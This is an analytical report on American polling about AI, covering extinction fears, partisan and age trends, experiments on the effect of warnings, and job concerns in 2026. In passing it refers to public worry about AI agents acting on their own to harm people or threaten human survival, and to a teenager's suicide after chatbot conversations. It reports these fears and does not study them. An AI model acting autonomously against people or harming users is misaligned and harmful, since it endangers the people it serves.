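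In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI will never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI will become so intellectually advanced that humans can't control it. At least 24% must have said both. People can consistently give both answers if they take "somewhat likely" to mean "might well happen", since they can think that of two incompatible futures. The overlap is a reason not to read "likely" as "more than 50%".

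The Observatory says that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that some answers are plainly inconsistent. Rethink Priorities used attention checks, which are questions that anyone reading properly will get right, and the AI Policy Institute gave less weight to people who failed such checks. Careless answers distort some question formats more than others. If 10% of people answer at random and only 20% of the rest think extinction likely, 23% will choose a "likely" answer when the question has two "likely" and two "unlikely" options. When people pick one cause from a list of ten, the same careless 10% add only about one point to AI's total.

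People may also hide what they think. Rethink Priorities asked respondents to guess what percentage of other Americans thought extinction by AI was at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, but only 9% of respondents said they thought so themselves. Some worried respondents may have hidden their view to avoid looking unhinged, or respondents may have been bad at guessing.

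On this evidence, many Americans are uneasy about AI and may express that unease when asked about extinction, but the percentage who do depends heavily on how the pollster asks. No single figure is the true share of believers. Changes in the answers to the same question over time are more informative, and YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* allows such a comparison because it repeats a question from 2023.

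### Checklist for a new poll

1. Does the question mention extinction, or something milder such as domination, loss of control or a "threat"?
2. Did people rate AI by itself, pick it from a list or think of it unprompted?
3. Did they say how likely it was or how concerned they were?
4. Was there a deadline?
5. Could they say "not sure", and does the headline add "somewhat" to "very"?
6. What did they read just before answering, and what was the alternative?
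7. Who paid for the poll, and did they publish all the questions?
8. Did the pollster draw people at random or use volunteers, and does the margin of error allow for weighting?
9. Has the same pollster asked the same question before?

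## What the public thinks and how it has changed

Several pollsters have asked Americans the same question about AI more than once, so their results can show how opinion has changed. YouGov has asked about AI ending the human race since 2023, and YouGov (2025) gives the results for March and June 2025. The Pew Research Center and Gallup have repeated more general questions, with results in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) and *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026). The April 2026 figure in the second row below is from YouGov (2026).

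| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | | | 46% | | 37% (March), 43% (June) | |
| AI's effects on society will be negative (YouGov) | | | | 34% (December) | 40% (March), 47% (June) | 46% (April) |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |
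| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | | | | | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative (Annenberg) | | | | | | 42% (February–March), 39% (June–July) |

On the extinction question, Americans were no more concerned in June 2025 than in April 2023. Concern rose six points between March and June 2025, barely more than chance would often produce in polls with a margin of error of about four points. Since then, concern has risen among liberals. According to YouGov, 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

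Opinion of AI in general has worsened, but not steadily. In Pew's polls, negative opinion jumped between December 2022 and the summer of 2023 and has barely changed since. Gallup found that opinion had improved by 2025 and then worsened again. The largest recent change is in the Quinnipiac University Poll, where the share expecting more harm than good rose by 11 points in the year to March 2026. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%. The rise in pessimism therefore probably came more from people who previously had no opinion than from former optimists.

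### Did concern rise after Coxon's post?

The best available comparison suggests that worry about everyday harm from AI did not rise much. Quinnipiac interviewed people on 19–23 March 2026, more than five months before Coxon posted on 8 September, and published its next poll on 30 September. The share expecting more harm than good went from 55% to 53%. If the September poll had the same margin of error as the March one, 3.3 points, the true change was probably between a fall of seven points and a rise of three.

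That question is about people's day-to-day lives, though, so someone could become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer. Quinnipiac asked about human survival in September but not in March. YouGov did repeat its extinction question, but a comparison between 2023 and 2026 covers more than three years of news.

The two waves of the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey help establish what the public thought before the post. The second ended on 19 July, just before OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Between the waves, the share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country barely moved, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it rose from 65% to 68%. Either change could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby, however, rose from 49% to 61% over the same four months, and by about as much among people who answered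 both times. Opinion on a particular AI issue can therefore shift quickly, and a survey of this size can detect it, but the survey found no such shift in the general outlook before September.

Concern may have risen later that month, judging by the title of YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers a poll taken on 18–21 September. But even a clear rise would not show that Coxon caused it. Between the spring and late September, Americans also heard about the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents at other companies, Amodei's call to slow down, and an election campaign in which data centres were an issue. Trump called the danger a hoax six days after Coxon's post. If Coxon frightened some people and Trump reassured others, the overall level of concern could have stayed the same even though many people changed their minds.

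Filling the gap by comparing different pollsters would also be a mistake. In January 2026, a Fox News poll described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 59% thought AI was moving too quickly. YouGov (2026) put the figure at 71% in May, and an AP-NORC poll put it at 64% in late September. The September figure is higher than January's but lower than May's, so the warnings would appear to have raised or lowered concern depending on which earlier poll was used for comparison.

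### The September polls

Pollsters asked about AI repeatedly in the three weeks after the post. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes an online poll of 2,064 adults by the London firm Public First for *Politico*. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on the AP-NORC poll, which used a probability sample of 2,140 adults. CBS News (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026) and Quinnipiac also asked about harm from AI.

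| Poll | Date in September 2026 | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Politico* | 13–15 | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% saw at least a moderate risk |
| CBS News | Published 18 | AI models acting on their own to harm people | Most were worried |
| Economist/YouGov | 18–21 | Seriousness of AI's risks | "Very serious" for 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans |
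| AP-NORC | 24–28 | Pace of development | 64% said too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% were concerned, 38% of them "very" |

In the Quinnipiac row, the 38% is a share of all adults, so about half of the concerned were very concerned.

Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) put the *Politico* figure in its headline, but some of the 63% may not be afraid. They consist of 17% who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% who saw a significant risk and 26% who saw a moderate one. People can recognize a risk without being frightened by it, as most people who fly do. This explanation fits the 17% less well, though it's doubtful that one adult in six has been living as if the end were almost certain. Some probably chose the top answer to show how strongly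 they felt.

Quinnipiac also asked people which of two dangers concerned them more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen. The warnings from Coxon and Hubinger were mainly about AI acting on its own, but even in the month when those warnings dominated the news, more people were worried about human misuse. The 73% concerned about human survival can include people who fear that a terrorist will use AI to make a plague, so that figure doesn't measure how many people expect AI to turn against humans.

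### What people hope for

Across two survey waves, Annenberg asked Americans about AI's impact on 13 areas, and medical research was the only one in which optimists outnumbered pessimists. In the February–March wave, 57% expected AI to have a positive impact on medical research and discoveries over the next ten years, and 16% expected a negative one. Among the other areas, the gap was narrowest for government services, at 24% positive and 31% negative, and widest for personal privacy, at 6% and 69%.

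People are less enthusiastic about AI in patient care than in medical research, though the two attitudes are compatible. In March, Quinnipiac found that 43% expected AI to do more good than harm in health care, while 45% expected more harm than good. Even if an AI tool were proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human, 81% would want both the AI and a human to read their scans, and 3% would rely on the AI alone.

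People also answer more hopefully when a question mentions science. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 35% that it would make life worse. When YouGov asked in the spring about AI's effects on society as a whole, 31% expected positive effects and 46% negative ones. When asked about their own lives, 31% expected positive effects and 28% negative ones.

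Many people are both hopeful and worried about AI, but how many depends on how balanced the two feelings must be to count. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 37% were equally concerned and excited. That excludes people who are very concerned and a little excited, whom Pew would count as more concerned. Gallup found that 52% thought AI did equal amounts of harm and good. Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement separately, and 80% were at least somewhat concerned while 35% were at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% must have been both. In the Wisconsin survey, 69.5% expected AI in science to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least 21% expected both.

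More people feel cautious or concerned about AI than hopeful. When YouGov let people choose as many feelings as they liked, 54% said they were cautious, 47% concerned, 23% hopeful, 23% scared and 16% excited.

### Why liberals and conservatives moved apart

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI would end humanity, but by 2026 they were 17 points apart. The gap had probably begun to open before Coxon's post. A YouGov poll in February and March 2026, which asked about *any* technology ending the human race, found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned.

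Trust changed even more. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, the figures were 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The total had stayed at about 46%, so anyone who looked only at the total would have thought nothing had happened. (Rutgers used volunteers rather than a probability sample, but a swing of more than ten points in opposite directions is hard to put down to that.)

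One possible explanation is that people's confidence in AI depends on who is in power. The first Rutgers survey took place under Biden and the last under Trump, who has treated AI as an economic priority and surrounded himself with people from the industry. Democrats would have lost confidence in AI as it came to look like Trump's project, and Republicans would have gained confidence for the same reason. Trump's "hoax" post can't have caused the switch, because Rutgers finished interviewing on 1 August, but it may have widened the gap afterwards. In May, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. In late September, AP-NORC found that about three quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so, though part of the wider gap could come from the change of pollster.

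If conservatives simply followed the president, their fear of extinction should have fallen after 2023, but it stayed the same. Events such as the hacking incidents may have raised everyone's concern while loyalty to Trump held conservatives' concern down, though several other explanations would also fit the figures. Following the president also doesn't easily explain Gallup's finding that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any political group.

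A second explanation is that conservatives have grown more comfortable with AI by using it, but the difference in use is too small to matter much. YouGov (2026) found in March that 28% of people who call themselves very conservative use AI regularly, compared with 18% of the very liberal. In Annenberg's second wave, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. Even if using AI caused all of that 25-point difference, ten more regular users in every hundred would lower a group's pessimism by only about 2.5 points. Annenberg also found that heavy use was nearly equal between the parties, at 33% of Democrats and 34% of Republicans.

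Another possibility is that Democrats dislike AI for other reasons and express that dislike when a pollster mentions extinction. They are more worried about AI's environmental effects, which 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected to be negative in Annenberg's second wave. But on AI's overall impact on the country, the parties were only five points apart, at 41% and 36%. A general dislike of AI is therefore unlikely to explain the 17-point gap on extinction.

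Party cues therefore seem the best of the three explanations, mainly because the timing fits. It also helps that the parties differ more in how concerned they are than in whether they are concerned at all. In March, Quinnipiac found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. Including those who were somewhat concerned raised the figures to 89% and 78%. In the *Politico* poll, taken while Trump was calling the risk a hoax, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. A headline about who finds the risks "very serious" will make the country look more divided than one about who finds them worth worrying about.

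Clearer Thinking asked people about 16 possible worries about AI and found that politics had no significant effect on their overall concern. Demographic and personal characteristics together explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people. Even where party averages differ, a person's party is therefore a poor predictor of how worried they are.

### Age, sex and use of AI

In Pew's polls, the overall share of people more concerned than excited about AI has been steady since 2023, but the table shows large changes within age groups.

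| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 | Change since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% | +13 |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% | +3 |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% | −12 |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% | −2 |

Concern has risen among young people about as much as it has fallen among people in their fifties and early sixties. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good also rose, from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. McClain and Park note that young adults tend to expect AI to make creativity and human connection rarer. Expectations of job losses have also risen fastest among young adults.

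Whether young people are now the most worried depends on the question. They were more likely than people over 60 to tell AP-NORC that AI is developing too fast, and more likely than people over 65 to tell Annenberg that it will be bad for the country (47% compared with 30%). In Pew's polls, the oldest group is still slightly more worried. When Quinnipiac asked in March whether people were concerned about AI, similar shares of Generation Z (78%) and baby boomers (82%) said they were.

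Women are more worried than men. In the same poll, 44% of women and 32% of men were very concerned, while 31% of women and 40% of men were excited. Clearer Thinking also found that being a woman predicted greater concern, but the effect was modest.

People who use AI a lot think better of it, but many still worry about it. In June 2025, YouGov found that 51% of weekly users expected AI to have a positive effect on society and 27% a negative one, nearly the reverse of the public as a whole. But in the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, almost the same as the 50% of all adults. In 2023, YouGov found that frequent users were much more concerned about extinction than people who never used AI. Frequent users may be more impressed by AI's ability both to help and to harm them. These polls don't show that using AI changes anyone's mind, because people who already like it are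 more likely to use it.

In a Quinnipiac poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. This doesn't show that people worry because they understand AI better, since they may misjudge how much they know. When Rutgers tested people on 12 statements about AI, daily users got 49% right, compared with 48% for everyone, even though 82% of daily users had said they understood the basics.

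### Other countries

Americans are among the people most uneasy about AI. Pew's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) compared concern and excitement about AI in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of people were more concerned than excited. That share was highest in the United States and Italy, at 50%, and lowest in South Korea, at 16%. In India, 89% trusted their own country to regulate AI, compared with 44% in the United States.

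That survey did not include China, but a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos did. In it, 83% of respondents in China thought products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos interviews people online, and its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country's population, so the true gap may be smaller, though it is unlikely to be zero.

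YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing concern in Britain in September 2026, after a week of warnings from the industry. The international surveys covered feelings and everyday products rather than extinction. Someone in Seoul or Shanghai could be delighted with AI products and still think there is some chance that a later system will kill everyone, as many American users apparently do.

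### Whom people trust, and what they want done

The public has little trust in the people giving the warnings. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, while only 3% had a lot. In Gallup's survey, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, and among adults under 30 that share fell from 30% to 20% in a year. In a May CBS News poll, large majorities thought AI companies were promoting the technology to gain power and to replace human workers.

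Even so, about half of the respondents in the *Politico* poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they are saying, while 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products look powerful. If that poll and Quinnipiac's are both right, at least roughly a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders but think their fear is sincere. The two views are compatible, because people can believe that AI leaders fear the technology and still not want them in charge of it.

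People have little more faith in politicians. About four in ten told AP-NORC that they trusted neither party on AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of it. Two thirds told CBS News in May that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure AI is used appropriately. Fox News found low confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI in both 2023 (39%) and 2026 (36%), and the drop is too small to mean much.

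Most Americans want the government to regulate AI. In April, 75% told YouGov that AI should be more regulated, and only 4% said it should be less regulated. When Rutgers asked people to choose, 59% preferred strict regulation because of the risks and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. Support for strict regulation was similar in both parties, at 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans. In September, 86% told Quinnipiac that companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

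More people want to slow AI development than stop it. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. In the *Politico* poll, 48% wanted a pause and 31% wanted development to continue. That poll didn't offer a slowdown as an option, which probably explains why a pause got much more support there than a stop did in Quinnipiac's poll. Among *Politico*'s respondents, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters supported a pause.

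The public doesn't seem to be most concerned about China getting ahead, which is the usual argument against slowing down AI. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China, although Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say so.

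People gave these answers when asked about AI, but few raise the subject themselves when asked what matters most. In The Argument's June 2026 poll, 27% of voters thought extinction by AI likely, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely and left AI off their list, which leaves about 2% who thought it likely and listed AI. That is about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely, compared with about one in eighteen other voters. Rounding makes both fractions rough, but expecting extinction seems to have made people hardly more likely to call AI a top issue.

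## Whether hearing a warning changes minds or behaviour

The September polls can't show whether Coxon's post frightened anyone, because Americans heard so much else about AI that month. In an experiment, researchers can isolate a warning's effect by showing it to randomly chosen people and comparing their answers with those of people who didn't see it. In a weaker design, researchers ask the same people the same questions before and after the warning.

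### An hour at Harvard

Kestin and Soares used the weaker design on 11 March 2026, at a public event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Nate Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded.

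About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. Most of the 89 (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 gave a higher answer and 6 a lower one. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change looks larger in the median, which moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range (50% to 70% using midpoints), because a median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle cross a boundary.

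The people who moved most were those who knew least about the subject:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The experts' fall comes from two people, so it means very little. The rest of the pattern is what we would expect if Soares's arguments caused the changes, since people who had already heard them had less to learn. Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, a large gain for one evening with one main speaker.

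But the surveys had no control group, and Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk. Some people might have raised their estimates after any hour spent thinking about the end of the world, or because they could tell which answer he hoped for. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they found Soares unconvincing, those who answered both would look more persuaded than the whole audience was.

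The audience had also chosen to attend a lecture whose title included the claim that everyone dies, and 57% of them already put the risk at 40% or more before it began. They may have been unusually open to the argument, or they may have had less room to raise their estimates than ordinary people. The study doesn't show which, so its six-point change can't be used to predict how other people would respond.

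### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, one read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, one read about benefits, and the control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent across topics, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

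The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, equivalent to about one person in four moving up one point. The third study also used a ten-point scale, on which the effect was proportionally smaller and could have been due to chance.

Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to test the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. If it does, readers of the extinction headlines should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. These are the differences between the two groups:

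| Rating of present harms | First measured | Third study |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | +0.36 (second study) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1–10) | −0.42 (second study) | +0.11 |

Five of the six differences are in the opposite direction to the one the objection predicts. The exception, −0.42, may be due to chance, because the researchers tested 69 preregistered hypotheses. Even if all 69 effects were zero, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% test by luck. After the researchers corrected for this, the −0.42 just missed significance, and it disappeared in the larger third study. Only the +0.18 clearly remained significant after the correction, and it suggests that reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms.

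*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is about right for the worries the public reports. But Hoes and Gilardi did not measure how legislators, editors or donors divide their time, and those people may well have to choose which risks to focus on.

The study's participants were Prolific volunteers who answered soon after reading, and most people's feeds don't show them five headlines about extinction in a row. The study also compared the topics of warnings, but not speakers or formats. To test whether a departing employee persuades better than a journalist, or a video better than text, researchers would have to keep the message the same and change only the speaker or the format. They would also have to question people again some weeks later to see whether any change in opinion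 lasted.

Why did these headlines have an effect when Field's warnings to AI researchers had no clear one? Researchers may be harder to move, but sample size could be the whole explanation. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups of n people each, the difference has to be roughly

**2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations**

Field had about 20 people per text, so a warning would have needed to shift opinion by about 0.9 standard deviations to be reliably detected, a very large effect for a few minutes of reading. With about 1,200 people per group, as in the third headline study, a shift of 0.11 standard deviations is enough.

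National polls can similarly miss a warning's effect, even when it changes the minds of several million people. Suppose 40% of adults came across Coxon's warning and it raised the share of them who were concerned by five points. The national figure would rise by two points, which is within the margin of error of nearly every poll in September.

### Which warnings people pick

In October 2025, the Seismic Foundation and its partners tested 18 warning messages they had written, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. They asked which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports the results.

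The method, called maximum difference scaling, works like this:

1. A respondent sees four of the 18 messages, drawn at random, and picks the most and the least compelling.
2. The respondent does this 15 times, and so sees each message three or four times.
3. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. One that they pick equally often as both scores about zero.

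In the simplest version, a message's score is the number of "most" picks minus the number of "least" picks, divided by the number of times it appeared. Each message in this test appeared about 3,500 times, so one picked as most compelling 1,200 times and least compelling 600 times would score (1,200 − 600) ÷ 3,500, or +17%. Because they have to choose, people can't call every message "very important", as they can when they rate messages separately.

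Messages about jobs did best, followed closely by the three about children, which did about equally well. Existential risk came last overall. The paper's abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the results section it ranks fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly because of Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

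Every "most" comes with a "least", so the scores of the 18 messages add up to zero, and one of the six themes has to come last even if all of them move people. The test is good evidence that messages about extinction move people less than messages about jobs do. It can't support the paper's conclusion that extinction messages fail to move people, because there was no comparison group that saw no messages. Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. A single line about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, and a clumsy line about extinction could lower that theme's score in the same way.

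In Seismic's own focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain. So although people chose jobs as the theme most likely to make them act, it may mostly lead them to retrain rather than to act politically.

### Why so few believers make it a priority

People who think AI is likely to cause human extinction don't necessarily treat it as a top political issue. In The Argument's June poll, 27% of voters called extinction by AI likely, but few of them put AI among their top two issues.

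Concern about the cost of living is a large part of why few voters name AI as a top issue. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) asked voters for the biggest and second-biggest issues facing the country, and 46% named the cost of living as one of the two, while 4% named AI. Alec Tyson, a pollster at Ipsos quoted by TechYes (2026), says there is only "a certain amount of oxygen" for the top issues. People who believe a catastrophe is coming in the distant future can still reasonably name a more immediate problem, such as paying the rent.

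Competition from other issues can't explain everything, however. It should make all voters less likely to list AI as a priority, but those who think extinction is likely should still list it far more often than the rest. In The Argument's poll, they listed it only slightly more often. Only about 60 of the 3,008 voters both thought extinction likely and listed AI, so the true gap could be a few points wider. Even then, most of those who think extinction is likely would have much the same priorities as everyone else.

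One reason may be that many people who call extinction "likely" in a survey don't quite believe it, since the answer commits them to nothing. Hoes and Gilardi's participants rated catastrophic outcomes as less likely within ten years than present harms, but about as serious if they did happen. That fits people who doubt that catastrophe will come, or will come soon, better than people who are indifferent to it.

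The Argument's own staff emphasise that the threat from AI still feels distant to voters. Lakshya Jain, its director of political data, compares AI to abortion. Ending Roe v. Wade was unpopular in polls, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court had done it. The poll contains a hint of the same pattern, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries except software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. The comparison does not extend to extinction, which would leave no voters to react, so a smaller harm would have to come first. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters.

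Some people may also feel that nothing can be done. In July 2026, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy, and voters who can't tell which candidate would reduce the risk have little reason to base their vote on it. The parties have little reason to make the choice clearer. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, found that only 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues. This evidence is indirect, because neither survey measured whether people who expect extinction feel powerless.

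More pressing needs best explain the low total. Doubt and distance better explain why believers differ so little from other respondents, but the polls don't distinguish between the two. Pollsters could start to separate them by asking the 27% when they expect a catastrophe.

### Did AI matter more by the midterms?

Telling whether the warning changed minds requires asking the same question before and after September, and the closest thing to a series ends two months before Coxon posted. Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026) repeated the Echelon question, and AI again got 4%. The next useful figure comes from an AP-NORC poll of 8–12 October, described in EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

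| Poll | Date in 2026 | What people chose | AI | Top issue listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echelon Insights | June | Two biggest issues | 4% | Cost of living, 46% |
| Puck | July | Two biggest issues | 4% | Cost of living, 45% |
| AP-NORC, in EconoTimes | October | Most important issues for their vote | 35% | The economy, 85% |

AP-NORC let people name several issues, so its 35% doesn't establish a ninefold rise in three months. The five issues that EconoTimes lists add up to 337%, so the average person named more than three. AI trailed the cost of living (84%), health care (69%) and the war with Iran (64%). Still, the result shows that many more people care about AI than the two-issue polls suggest, because those polls left out anyone who ranked it below their top two.

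There are signs of a slower rise. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues but had gained more importance than any other. It was still far from the top on election day. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, which leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues, including AI. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, health care and Iran led Gallup's pre-election poll.

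AI reached voters more effectively through data centres than through warnings of catastrophe. In Gallup's October poll, 30% of registered voters said the construction of data centres was extremely important to their vote, compared with 47% for the situation in Iran. Quinnipiac found in September that 72% opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of those who voted did too. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac told EconoTimes that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address". This fits the explanation from distance, since data centres bring AI physically close to people. It does not show that voters had accepted Coxon's warning, because someone can oppose a data centre over its electricity use without expecting AI to cause a catastrophe.

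### What people do

Most of these studies measured what people say, which can be a poor guide to what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both. In its first experiment, people who talked to a chatbot that argued for a petition were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign it than people in the control group. The petitions were real and covered subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. The researchers compared 15 versions of the chatbot, made from five AI models and three kinds of conversation, and found no correlation between how much a version raised support for a petition and how much it increased signing.

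If warnings about AI work the same way, the warnings that most raise people's estimates of the chance of extinction may not be the ones that get them to write to Congress. But a chatbot that answers each person's doubts is very different from a post on X, and signing a petition takes only seconds.

Petitions about AI itself provide only total signature counts, which don't show how many signatories were persuaded by a warning and how many had already been worried for years. The 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence each gathered tens of thousands of signatures. That is a lot for an open letter, but far fewer than the tens of millions of American voters who think extinction is likely, if The Argument's poll is right.

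Internet searches come closer to showing a response. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* used Google data from August 2021 to September 2025 and found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout. They peaked in late May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety released its statement, whose signatories included the heads of three AI labs. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with news coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. That coverage apparently prompted more searches about regulation than the statement had. The paper notes that search data are volatile, and people who were frightened in 2023 may have used other search terms. The data also end a year before Coxon's post.

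Seismic used a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries to look for those most likely to act. It identified groups that worry about AI and also tend to vote, protest or sign petitions. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites", one of these groups, are keen AI users who fear for their own jobs. These people might be good recruits for a campaign, but the survey did not test whether hearing a warning would lead them to act.

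The only evidence of how people responded to Coxon is anecdotal, such as Sheryl Crow's appeal to her followers. We can't tell from it how many readers went on to donate, join a protest, call a senator or delete a chatbot from their phone. Usage figures alone wouldn't be enough to work out how many deleted a chatbot, because many people who dislike AI may never have used it much.

The accounts of distress are anecdotal too. Tenbarge heard from many anxious readers, but people who write to a journalist about their fear are likely to be among the most frightened. Rethink Priorities' low estimate of daily worry about AI dates from 2023 and may be out of date. An average can also hide severe distress among a small share of readers. If a warning left 1% of a million readers unable to sleep, that would be 10,000 people, but the mean on a ten-point scale would barely move.

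## Viral claims about lost jobs and what people expect for work

Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, posted an essay about lost jobs called "Something Big Is Happening" on 9 or 10 February 2026, seven months before Coxon resigned. It got about half as many views on X as Coxon's opening post eventually did. Coxon reported what people say inside two labs, whereas Shumer builds products on other companies' models and wrote for people who had never followed AI.

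### What the essay claimed

Shumer's essay begins in February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and life was about to change within three weeks. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a shortened version for Fortune, Shumer (2026) wrote that we are in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. He based this on his own job, where he would describe an app, leave his computer for four hours and come back to find the app built, tested and usually perfect. He expected lawyers, accountants, writers and other people who work on a screen to have the same experience within one to five years. He argued that earlier machines had left workers something else to retrain for, but AI is getting better at everything at once.

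The comparison with 2020 illustrates how few people notice a danger early, but it is a poor guide to how quickly AI might eliminate jobs. In 2020 US unemployment rose from 3.5% to nearly 15% in two months, and AI had caused nothing like that by the summer of 2026. The comparison also makes the AI warning seem more credible by linking it to one that everyone remembers because it came true.

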